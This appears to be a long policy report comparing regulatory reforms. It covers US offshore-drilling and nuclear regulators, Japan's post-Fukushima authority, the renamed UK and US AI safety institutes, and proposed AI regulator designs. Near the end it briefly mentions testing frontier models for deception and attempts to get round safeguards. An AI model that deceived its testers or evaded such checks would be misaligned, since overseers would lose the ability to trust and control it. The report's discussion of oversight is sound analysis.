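Its February 2016 report found that the bureau was still investigating incidents under policies from before Deepwater Horizon. Earlier reviews had criticised these policies for not requiring staff to plan an investigation, document their evidence or check the quality of the result. The bureau also had no criteria for choosing between a warning, a fine and a stronger penalty. It admitted in its planning documents that this led to inconsistent decisions and left companies unsure what to expect.

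After the spill, investigators worried that managers responsible for oil production had given too little weight to the environment. The bureau therefore had its regional environmental staff report to a division at headquarters. A later internal restructuring put them back under the regional directors, and the auditors found no explanation for this in the planning documents. Though minor on the organisation chart, the change reversed one of the few structural reforms that had altered whose approval field employees needed.

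The March 2017 report was about leadership. Since 2012 the bureau had been developing a way to target extra inspections at the facilities where an accident was most likely. Headquarters designed it with little advice from the regions. When staff tried it in 2015, they found the risk model of limited use for ranking facilities and the inspection instructions unclear, and the bureau stopped the trial. The bureau had also tried three times to develop measures of its own performance and had adopted none.

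The auditors described a lack of trust between headquarters and field staff. Even the ethics reform had contributed, because staff were unsure which allegations the official handling misconduct cases would refer to the inspector general, or who that official reported to. This uncertainty gave them a reason not to make complaints.

These findings concern procedures and plans, and an inspector can do careful work under an outdated manual. The auditors also credited the bureau with progress in later years. But the failures of 2016 and 2017 involved practices that a split does not change by itself, such as how staff investigate accidents or decide on penalties. The bureau had not handled leasing or revenue for more than four years when the first report appeared.

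### Carrigan's dissent

Christopher Carrigan argued in his work on the Minerals Management Service that the usual diagnosis behind the split was wrong, although his comparison of federal agencies found lower scores at those with several missions.

He pointed out that revenue collection was already separate in practice. The people who counted royalties worked in their own division, mostly in Colorado, and had little to do with the engineers who approved wells in the Gulf. The worst of the 2008 scandal was in the revenue division, so it was poor evidence about drilling safety.

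Carrigan thinks politics explains more of the agency's leniency. In 1995 Congress cut royalties on new deep-water leases to encourage drilling. In 2008, with petrol above $4 a gallon, President George W. Bush lifted a ban on drilling off much of the coast, and Congress let its own ban expire. On 31 March 2010, less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama proposed opening more areas. In helping companies to drill, the agency was doing what elected politicians of both parties had asked for, and much of the public agreed, so its behaviour can be explained without capture by the industry.

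The rules since the split fit his account. The safety bureau tightened its requirements for controlling wells in 2016 under Obama, relaxed some of them in 2019 under Donald Trump and restored some of them in 2023 under Joe Biden. Its name, structure and formal mission were the same throughout.

Carrigan also thought that critics had misunderstood the agency's fees. A company that leases a block of seabed pays rent until production starts, then pays royalties. The agency could keep part of the rent but none of the royalties. Around 2010, the rent on a typical deep-water block of 5,760 acres was $11 an acre, or $63,360 a year. When a block began producing, the pool of rent that helped fund the agency shrank by that amount. If the agency refused to let the company drill, the rent continued until the lease ended. An agency that made decisions to protect its budget should therefore have been too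 strict.

The incentive was probably weak in either direction, because Congress decided how much rent the agency could keep and the engineer who approved a permit received none of the money. But it still counts against the claim that the agency was lenient with drillers because their payments funded it. Congress raised inspection fees after the spill. Under the 2012 rates, a production facility paid between $10,500 and $31,500 a year depending on its number of wells, and a deep-water rig paid $30,500 for each inspection. The safety bureau's income now grows with offshore activity, so on this point the reform moved the incentive in the direction critics had feared.

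Carrigan's argument is stronger on revenue than on leasing. The same regional managers in the Gulf had been responsible for both leasing the seabed and regulating activity on it, so a manager who had to choose between finishing a lease sale and improving inspections faced the multitask problem. The Lake Charles gifts were also in the safety branch, but the inspectors there did not collect revenue. Investigators described cultural capture among them, which a separate safety bureau would inherit if it recruited from the same towns.

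He also thought separation would make coordination harder. The officials who decide where to lease need to know what engineers have learned about hazards there, and the safety bureau relies on the leasing bureau's environmental reviews when it considers a permit. After 2011 the two bureaus had to write agreements on what each would supply to the other. Nobody has measured whether the benefits of the split outweighed the added burden of coordination.

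### The merger of 2026

In January 2011 the national commission asked Congress to pass a law creating an independent safety agency whose head would serve a fixed term. Congress never did, and Salazar's order remained the legal basis for the two bureaus. In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would merge them into a Marine Minerals Administration.

The new name puts minerals first and leaves out safety and enforcement, but the evidence of 2010 suggests that the name matters less than the reporting lines. If inspectors and permit engineers keep their own chain of command up to the national head, their work may change little, and leasing and safety staff may find it easier to share information. If regional directors are again responsible for both lease sales and inspections, the manager who decides whether to send another engineer to a difficult well will also have to deliver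 a lease sale. Two useful signs would be the rank of the most senior official who deals only with safety, and who can overrule a refusal to let a company drill.

A merger also has a drawback that does not depend on its design. Some staff have already been through the new name, the removal of the revenue office, the split and the safety bureau's internal restructuring. If the Antwerp research is right, they will be a little slower to raise awkward problems and more inclined to look for signals from the secretary's office. The department could check this by comparing how often inspectors issue formal notices for the same kinds of fault before and after the merger, and by asking staff the two Norwegian questions about silence now and in two years.

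## Nuclear regulators rebuilt after failures in the United States and Japan

The United States and Japan both took nuclear safety regulation away from a body that also promoted nuclear power. The US Congress did so in 1974, amid public distrust and an energy shortage, and Japan's parliament did so in 2012, after three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Each new regulator drew most of its initial staff from the old one. The American regulator is now being rebuilt again, this time to make it approve reactors faster.

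### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue its weapons programme, encourage companies to develop nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the safety work in 1975, describes these three jobs in its history of the period as in many respects "inseparable and incompatible". It says the AEC put its military and promotional duties first.

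The AEC's duty to promote nuclear power affected what it was willing to regulate. In the late 1960s, critics wanted it to stop nuclear plants from releasing warm water that could harm fish. The AEC replied that it had legal power only over radiation, and the courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed bills to let it regulate warm water, the AEC opposed them unless coal and oil plants faced the same rules. It feared that the cost of cooling equipment would put nuclear power at a disadvantage.

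The AEC also mishandled doubts about emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a reactor core from melting if it loses its normal coolant. When small-scale tests gave worrying results, the AEC tried to keep them from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. In June 1971 it issued interim rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. At the time, power companies were pressing for faster licences, and the AEC's chair was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor. But the NRC also credits the AEC's safety staff with imposing requirements that the industry opposed.

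A new chair, James Schlesinger, tried to change the agency's outlook without changing the law. In October 1971 he told an industry audience that the AEC's job was to be a referee, not to fight the industry's battles. Environmentalists welcomed the speech, but disputes over cooling and nuclear waste continued to damage the AEC's credibility.

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), giving reactor development to a new energy research agency and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics of the AEC wanted a stricter regulator, but after the Arab oil embargo Nixon had asked for an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up. The AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC and continued the same licensing and rule-making. The main legal difference was that officials responsible for developing reactors could no longer overrule the regulatory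 staff.

### What the Kemeny Commission found

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation reached the surrounding area. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of inquiry led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and college president.

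The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* concluded that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. A serving NRC commissioner told the inquiry that the agency was still geared to nurturing a growing industry. The inquiry also saw the "old promotional philosophy" in key officials below the top level.

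The Kemeny Commission supported this judgement with examples from the NRC's daily work. When a safety problem affected many plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license a plant before anyone had solved it. The agency was reluctant to apply new standards to plants that already had licences. Its inspectors often made no independent checks, and their manual was so long that many did not understand what they were supposed to do. The damaged reactor had received its licence 13 months before the accident with safety issues still open, and two NRC offices shared responsibility for the reactor.

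Promotion does not explain all of this. The NRC concentrated on equipment and paid little attention to the people operating it, a mistake that engineers with no interest in promoting nuclear power could also make. Witnesses before the Kemeny Commission repeatedly used the word "mindset". The multitask problem, which moving promotion to another agency did not address, may also have played a part, because applicants complain about licensing delays, while an unsolved fault in a running plant may attract no attention for years.

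### What changed after Three Mile Island

The Kemeny Commission wanted a single administrator from outside the NRC to replace the five commissioners and bring in "new blood". *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the Government Accountability Office's review of the agency's first five years, also called for more aggressive leadership. In 1980, Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chair more authority over staff and emergencies. The agency kept its name and its responsibility for safety.

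The larger changes were in procedures. The NRC stationed at least two inspectors at each plant site and tightened operator training and testing. It set up an office to look for patterns in equipment faults, because similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants before the accident and nobody had passed on the lesson. It also stopped granting operating licences until February 1980. The industry created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979.

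By 1994 the industry was complaining that the NRC was too strict. A consulting firm's report for the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, called the NRC's approach "negative and punitive". The industry had an interest in complaining, but the NRC's chair, Ivan Selin, also suspected that the agency had imposed some costs that safety did not justify. These complaints suggest that the agency was no longer nurturing the industry as it had in the 1970s.

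It is hard to say how much of this came from the new procedures, because the NRC received no applications for construction permits after 1978 and had finished most of its remaining licensing work a decade later, so its staff had more time to oversee operating plants anyway. The NRC also still deferred to plant owners at times. In late 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection, and workers later found a deep hole in the lid of the plant's reactor vessel. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had largely driven the decision.

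### The American reforms since 2024

The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include a commitment to regulate efficiently, without "unnecessarily" limiting the use of nuclear energy. Kaufman (2025), in *Resignation of a top US nuclear regulator seen as an attack*, interprets the change as allowing the NRC to consider the risks of building too few reactors and depending more on polluting fuels. Unlike the AEC, the NRC still does not develop reactors, but a manager who wants to shorten a safety review can now cite the mission statement.

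In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12. According to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), caps on the fees the NRC can recover enforce these deadlines. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so the caps give it a financial reason to finish quickly. If a reviewer's doubts about a cooling system would take another 5,000 staff hours to resolve, at $300 an hour, and the applicant has already paid the maximum, the agency has to find the $1.5 million elsewhere. The Food and Drug Administration also has review deadlines, but a company owes it the same fee however long the review takes.

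The following month Trump fired Christopher Hanson. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that Seth Cohen, a lawyer working on nuclear policy at the Energy Department, told colleagues that summer to assume the NRC would do whatever they told it to. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, resigned in July with a year left in her term, saying she wanted to focus on her family.

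The NRC also lost about 500 people on net in the two years to June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026. Congress had given the agency new powers to hire directly and to pay more, but by July 2026 it had used neither. It had, however, awarded performance bonuses to 18 people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell warned senators in May that interns and fellows would replace the most experienced experts, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

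Several other changes affect how much independent checking the NRC does:

- In March 2026 CNN reported a proposal to cut yearly inspection hours at existing plants by 40 per cent, though not the hours of the inspectors based at each plant (Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*).
- The reorganisation announced in February puts licensing and inspection under the same managers. This could prevent the divided responsibility found at Three Mile Island, but those managers will also have licensing deadlines to meet.
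- Under an October rule, applicants may reuse test data from the Energy and Defense Departments. The NRC says it will still review each application independently (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*).
- A rule published on 17 November would narrow the work of the NRC's outside safety committee and end its regular reviews of the agency's research. It takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026)).

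### Was the old caution worth its cost?

Supporters of the reforms argue that slow reviews also harm the public, because unbuilt reactors cannot replace coal plants. A larger staff did not guarantee faster reviews. The NRC grew to about 4,000 people by 2010 and still took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an article defending the reforms. In September 2026, with about 2,500 staff, the agency approved construction of a small reactor, the BWRX-300, in 14 months, compared with its earlier estimate of 36.

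The quick approval is encouraging but does not show that the review was equally thorough. Canada's regulator had already licensed construction of the same design in 2025, which may have made the American review easier. GAO considered it too soon to judge whether the new methods made up for the lost staff, though according to Freedom Bunker, most of the people GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or delays.

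Critics fear that the NRC will now defer to the White House and the industry. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired it under President Obama, told ProPublica that nobody could know whose interests it was serving. Some people in the industry are also uneasy. Mark Nelson, a nuclear consultant, told Kaufman that the NRC's independence protects reactor projects in court, so a licence that looks political could lose a developer more time than it saved.

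The NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, has promised senators no rubber-stamping. But at the agency's annual conference he defined success as "shovels in the ground", according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). If the NRC cuts inspection hours, it should also publish how many serious faults its inspectors find, so that construction starts are not its only measure of success. If a 40 per cent cut in hours led to a 40 per cent fall in faults found, with plants in the same condition, that would suggest the lost hours were as useful as the rest. If the number hardly fell, supporters of the cut could reasonably say the agency had dropped its least useful checks.

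The treatment of dissent will also matter. NRC staff can file a formal "differing professional opinion" to dispute a technical decision. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, recommended faster answers and ways to settle these disputes without escalating them. Faster answers would help an engineer whose objection might otherwise come too late, but an informal settlement could leave her with no written answer.

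### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Before 2012 Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials rotated between posts in the ministry, so someone could regulate reactors for a few years and then return to promoting them. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission gave advice.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. In July 2012 a parliamentary inquiry chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa concluded that the accident was man-made and that the industry had captured its regulators. TEPCO and the safety agency had both known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a total loss of power at the plant, but the agency had not made the company act. In the 1990s a government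 advisory commission had asked power companies to help write the justification for leaving long power failures out of regulation.

These examples are good evidence of capture because they date from before the accident and show what the industry gained. Less convincingly, Kurokawa's preface to the English edition traced the disaster to Japanese habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming national culture excuses the people who made the decisions. National culture also cannot explain why the same country might get a stricter regulator afterwards.

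### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

In August 2011 the government planned to merge the two old bodies into an agency under the environment ministry, as Carrigan recounts. Parliament instead chose a more independent body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its chair and four other members to five-year terms with parliament's consent. It is attached to the environment ministry, but the minister cannot direct its safety decisions. The authority holds most of its meetings in public.

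Most of the authority's first staff of nearly 500 came from the old safety agency. The new law therefore restricted staff from returning to bodies that promote nuclear power, with exceptions allowed during the first five years. Officials whom the authority could not easily replace now had less reason to worry about annoying the ministry, because they no longer had to expect it to decide their next jobs. In 2014 the authority absorbed a technical support organisation and gained several hundred specialists.

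New safety standards followed in Japan in July 2013. They required stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis and preparations for a severe accident, and they applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. The Kemeny Commission had criticised the NRC for its reluctance to apply new standards to existing reactors. Japanese companies had to show that their reactors met the standards before restarting them, and no Japanese power reactor was running between September 2013 and August 2015.

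### Has the authority been firm?

By the end of 2025 the authority had approved 18 reactors under the new standards, and 14 had restarted. It had refused one, unit 2 at the Tsuruga plant, because the owner could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. That decision came in November 2024, nine years after the company applied. The number of refusals understates how strict the authority was, because owners closed many older reactors instead of paying to meet the new standards.

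Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has kept reactors offline even after approving them. Companies had five years to build backup facilities in case of terrorist attacks, and in 2019 the authority refused to extend the deadline. Kyushu Electric had to shut down both reactors at its Sendai plant in 2020 until it finished the work. The authority also barred TEPCO from moving fuel at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant from 2021 until December 2023 because of serious security failures. TEPCO restarted a reactor there in January 2026, its first since the Fukushima disaster.

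That same month, Chubu Electric admitted that it might have chosen earthquake data selectively to understate the risk at its Hamaoka plant, and the authority stopped its review. The response was firm, but the authority still depended on the company's data. It had broadly accepted the company's earthquake estimate in 2023 and learned of the problem through a tip.

The authority has been less firm with the government. In 2023 the government wanted to let reactors run for longer than 60 years by not counting time spent shut down. The change would move the limit on operating life from the law that the authority administers to one under the economy ministry. The authority agreed by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said the change did not improve safety, and some members who voted for it complained of being rushed. The authority's officials had also met the ministry's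 energy officials privately at least seven times before the members began their own discussion. Former economy ministry officials held the top three posts in the authority's secretariat at the time, despite the limits on returning to the ministry.

International reviewers have generally approved of the authority. In 2016, an International Atomic Energy Agency team praised its independence and openness, but found its inspections too rigid and advised it to recruit more skilled staff. Japan introduced a new inspection system in 2020 that gave inspectors freer access to plants. The praise deserves some caution, because in 2007 a similar team had judged the old safety agency to be effectively independent. The criticism of inspections is more useful, since it concerned a specific practice that Japan then changed.

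### What differed between the two rebuilds

| | United States, 1974–75 | United States, after 1979 | Japan, from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the change | Distrust of the AEC and an energy shortage | A partial meltdown | Three meltdowns |
| Main legal change | Promotion moved to another agency | More authority for the chair | New commission, and new standards for old reactors |
| Staff | Carried over | Mostly stayed | Mostly carried over, with limits on returning |
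| Reactors at the time | Running | Mostly running, with new licences paused | Nearly all shut down |
| Work on new plants | Many applications | No new applications | Almost none |

Whether a reactor is already running may matter as much as anything in the law. A plant with a fault usually kept running while the NRC hesitated, but Japanese reactors stayed shut while Japan's authority hesitated, and the daily losses gave their owners a strong reason to supply better evidence. Even a timid official would look strict in the Japanese authority's position. Public opposition and court orders also kept some Japanese reactors closed, regardless of the authority's view.

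With so many differences and only two countries, nobody can tell whether Japan's regulator became stricter because of its independent commission, the new standards, the limits on staff or the shock of the disaster. Japan made most of these changes within about two years, so their timing does not help separate their effects. The American case is a little more informative because the changes were spread out. In 1974 Congress took away the regulator's job of promoting nuclear power but left its staff and procedures largely alone, and in 1979 the Kemeny Commission found that the old outlook remained. This is evidence that separating regulation from promotion was not enough by itself to change that outlook, at least within five years, though it may have made later changes easier.

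## The renamed AI safety institutes of the United Kingdom and the United States

In 2025 ministers renamed the British and American AI safety institutes by announcement, whereas legislatures had rebuilt the nuclear regulators by passing laws. Each institute stayed in its existing department and gained no power over developers, which should make the effect of a new name easier to see. But the two governments also funded, staffed and supported their institutes very differently.

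### How Britain built its institute

By 2022 the British government had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy, in which existing regulators would supervise the use of AI lightly, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy. In April 2023 it announced a £100 million taskforce to help Britain build and adopt large AI models safely. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned against a race to build superhuman AI, as chair, and research on dangerous capabilities soon became the taskforce's main work. This was the biggest change of purpose in its history, and it came before the new names. The Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November.

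The government wanted the institute to work like a "startup within government", and it hired quickly. The Centre for Future Generations reports that 81 days after naming its leader, the taskforce had recruited people with more than 50 years of combined technical experience at leading AI companies, and later tripled that total. Early recruits included Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Job advertisements later offered technical staff up to £145,000, more than half of it as an allowance on top of a civil service salary. Many still took a pay cut to join, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint.

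### The American institute

The United States announced its institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards for industry. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, soon joined as head of AI safety. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. By December, more than 280 organisations had joined the institute's research consortium, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

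The American institute differed most clearly from the British one in its funding. It received $10 million for 2024/25 and depended on Congress for money each year, while Britain had promised to maintain its institute's yearly funding until 2030. The two institutes still worked closely together. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results.

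### What ministers announced

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the name AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work "won't change". But the release also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and announced a new team to study criminal misuse. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the institute's original purpose, which was to explore all the risks of AI, from bias to a complete loss of human control.

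Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision to the chair of a House of Commons committee. He said that other parts of his department would handle bias, and that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also wrote that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was much harsher about the institute he was renaming. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. Although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone, he promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

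The US institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would still develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to assess rival countries' AI, including for hidden backdoors, and to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

The American centre changed its name again in 2026. In late September President Trump ordered departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", while keeping the existing legal definition, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list of tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

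### Before and after

The table compares each body before and after its 2025 renaming.

| Measure | UK before | UK after | US before | US after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | Explore all risks, from bias to loss of control | Serious risks with security implications | Advance the science of AI safety | Serve as industry's main contact; test for demonstrable security risks; assess foreign AI |
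| Research topics | Misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems, safeguards | Much the same without a focus on bias, plus criminal misuse | Model testing and security, deepfake detection | Model security, Chinese models, monitoring after release |
| Published model evaluations | Joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1; full count not established | Open and closed models; full count not established | Joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Several on Chinese models, then a halt by August 2026; full count not established |
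| Technical staff | Over 30 in May 2024 | Over 100 in September 2026 | Not established | Not established, but some have left |
| Leaders | Ian Hogarth, chair from June 2023 | Hogarth at the renaming; Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors in November 2026 | Elizabeth Kelly, February 2024 to February 2025 | Two directors came and went between April and July 2026; acting head since |
| Budget | £100m at the start | About £66m a year, with another £120m announced in October 2026 | $10m for 2024/25 | $10m a year |
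| Access to developers' models | Voluntary; full terms not established | Voluntary; research agreement with Google DeepMind | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary; current terms not established |

### Label, redirection or signal

The new names may have left the institutes' work unchanged, redirected it, or signalled a change that was already under way. Monthly records of how staff divided their time would help to distinguish these possibilities. The division of time would stay the same if only the name changed, begin to shift after the announcement if the renaming redirected the work, and begin to shift before the announcement if the renaming signalled an existing change.

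Publications are a poorer guide than the projects staff started after the renaming, because papers appear long after the work begins. For example, the British institute published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science* in December 2025, but researchers could have begun it before the renaming.

The evidence mostly supports the view that the British institute changed its name rather than its work. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. That October, a minister still listed risks from autonomous systems among its research areas, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In November 2026 its directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls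 for global action*. If the institute had become mainly a crime and defence laboratory, it would probably have dropped these subjects.

The institute also redirected some of its work, since the criminal misuse team was new. The loss from dropping bias is harder to judge, because nobody has shown how much work the institute had done on it. Hogarth said at the time that the focus had been on security from the start, though he had an interest in stressing continuity. AI Now interpreted the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses. The public record cannot rule this out, because the institute would be unlikely to publish classified work.

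Opinions differed more on the American renaming. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the body's main role was "more or less the same", and an advocacy group quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed the continuation of the body's core mission. Carvao (2025) instead saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. By March 2026, Wallsten was describing the original institute as "dismantled and repurposed".

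The centre kept testing American models after June 2025. That year it found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed. But the evaluations it published were increasingly of Chinese models. It reported on DeepSeek's models in 2025, and NIST published the centre's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026. This shift matches Lutnick's list of tasks and is the best evidence that the centre's direction really changed when it was renamed. It could also have happened simply because anyone can download these models and test them without the developer's consent.

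Some of the change had begun before Lutnick's announcement, so it partly confirmed what staff already knew. The institute set up a national security testing group with the defence, energy and homeland security departments in November 2024, under President Biden. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, and Kelly left the next month. In March, Wired reported that NIST had stopped mentioning AI safety in its instructions to the institute's outside research partners.

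The larger break began in April 2026, about five months before the order that led to the second renaming. A new director took over the centre that month and lost the job within days (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting head of the centre (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety assessments.

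The White House was also becoming more involved. In the spring, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, Lutnick had invited two of its officials to help manage the centre, and in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. These events matter more to an evaluator than either new name because they affect who approves her report and whether the public sees it. They began ten months after the first renaming, so the name alone is unlikely to explain them.

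### Why the same kind of change had different effects

When the institutes were renamed, an engineer with a job offer from a developer had much better reasons to leave the American institute than the British one. The British government had promised to fund its institute for several more years, the chair was staying, and the minister had just said that the institute's work wouldn't change. The American institute's first director had left four months earlier, Congress had to renew its budget every year, and the secretary in charge had just associated the old institute with censorship.

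Size also affects how much each departure matters. With more than 100 technical staff, the British institute can lose three chemists and still have others who can judge a chemical weapons test, while the same departures might leave a much smaller centre with none. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's.

Political support for the institute in Britain has outlasted changes of government. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, and Labour governments have kept and enlarged it, most recently with the extra £120 million reported in AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Henry de Zoete, one of its current directors, helped to found it while advising Sunak on AI.

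Two institutes are too few to show how much of the difference came from money, leaders or political support, especially since a government that values an institute will probably provide all three. Lack of money alone does not explain the American institute's later silence, because its budget was already small in 2024, when it was hiring well-known researchers and publishing joint evaluations.

Being close to the head of government has also had different results. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that Burnham asked the British institute to publish its directors' warning letter. Critics of the American arrangement fear that White House supervision could lead officials to soften or withhold findings, while supporters hope it will bring the centre more attention and money. American staff have been through two renamings and a change in whom they answer to within 18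 months. According to the Antwerp research on repeated reform, this could make them slightly less willing to raise problems.

The British institute has been slower to answer Parliament than to answer the prime minister. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, asked in July 2026 to meet the institute and did not get confirmation until September.

### Voluntary access and candour

Neither body can compel a developer to hand over a model, so each has a reason not to embarrass the companies it tests. A British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the UK institute was one of only a few organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the same debate, another speaker said that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to anyone who wasn't a US citizen. British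 access may therefore depend on the American government as well as on the company.

Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work. Companies may also value discretion, and Mint reports that the institute's staff have signed strict non-disclosure agreements. Confidentiality can help safety, because developers may share more with testers who will not publish it. It also lets developers fix faults before attackers learn of them, although the public cannot tell whether they have done so.

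Depending on developers for access probably affects some findings more than others. Testers can criticise an open model freely because its developer cannot withdraw access. The AI Security Institute published an estimate that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. General warnings are also fairly safe. The directors could tell Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" without giving any one company a reason to withhold its next model. It is riskier to report that a particular company's unreleased model failed a test.

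Selective publication can mislead even if every published report is accurate. Suppose an institute tests 20 models, of which five have a serious fault. It publishes reports on 12 of the 15 sound models but only one of the faulty ones. A reader sees one serious fault in 13 reports, a rate of about 8 per cent, when the true rate is 25 per cent. Of the seven models with no published report, four are faulty.

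The loss of directors and staff or caution about the White House could explain why the American centre halted its assessments. Pressure from developers could also be a reason, but OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. NIST has still published its guidance on handling incidents during training and testing under the centre's newest name.

An institute could reduce the problem by publishing the name of every model it tests and the date of the test, even when it keeps the results confidential. Readers could then see which reports were missing. They could also tell whether the American centre had stopped testing new models or had only stopped publishing the results.

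## Designs for AI safety regulators compared

An AI safety institute without legal powers can test only what a developer agrees to hand over. By late 2026, governments, companies and researchers had proposed ways to go further, ranging from a body funded by developers to a state agency that could punish them.

### An industry-funded standards body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, licenses their staff and watches the markets for manipulation. It is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

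In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models with the body for up to 30 days before release. It would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

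Hassabis argues that industry money would let the body hire first-rate technical staff and buy the computing power needed for large-scale testing. It could update its tests every few months, and eventually write secret ones that developers could not train for. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough. Federal supervision could be useful for this, because rivals who privately agreed to slow down might face antitrust lawsuits.

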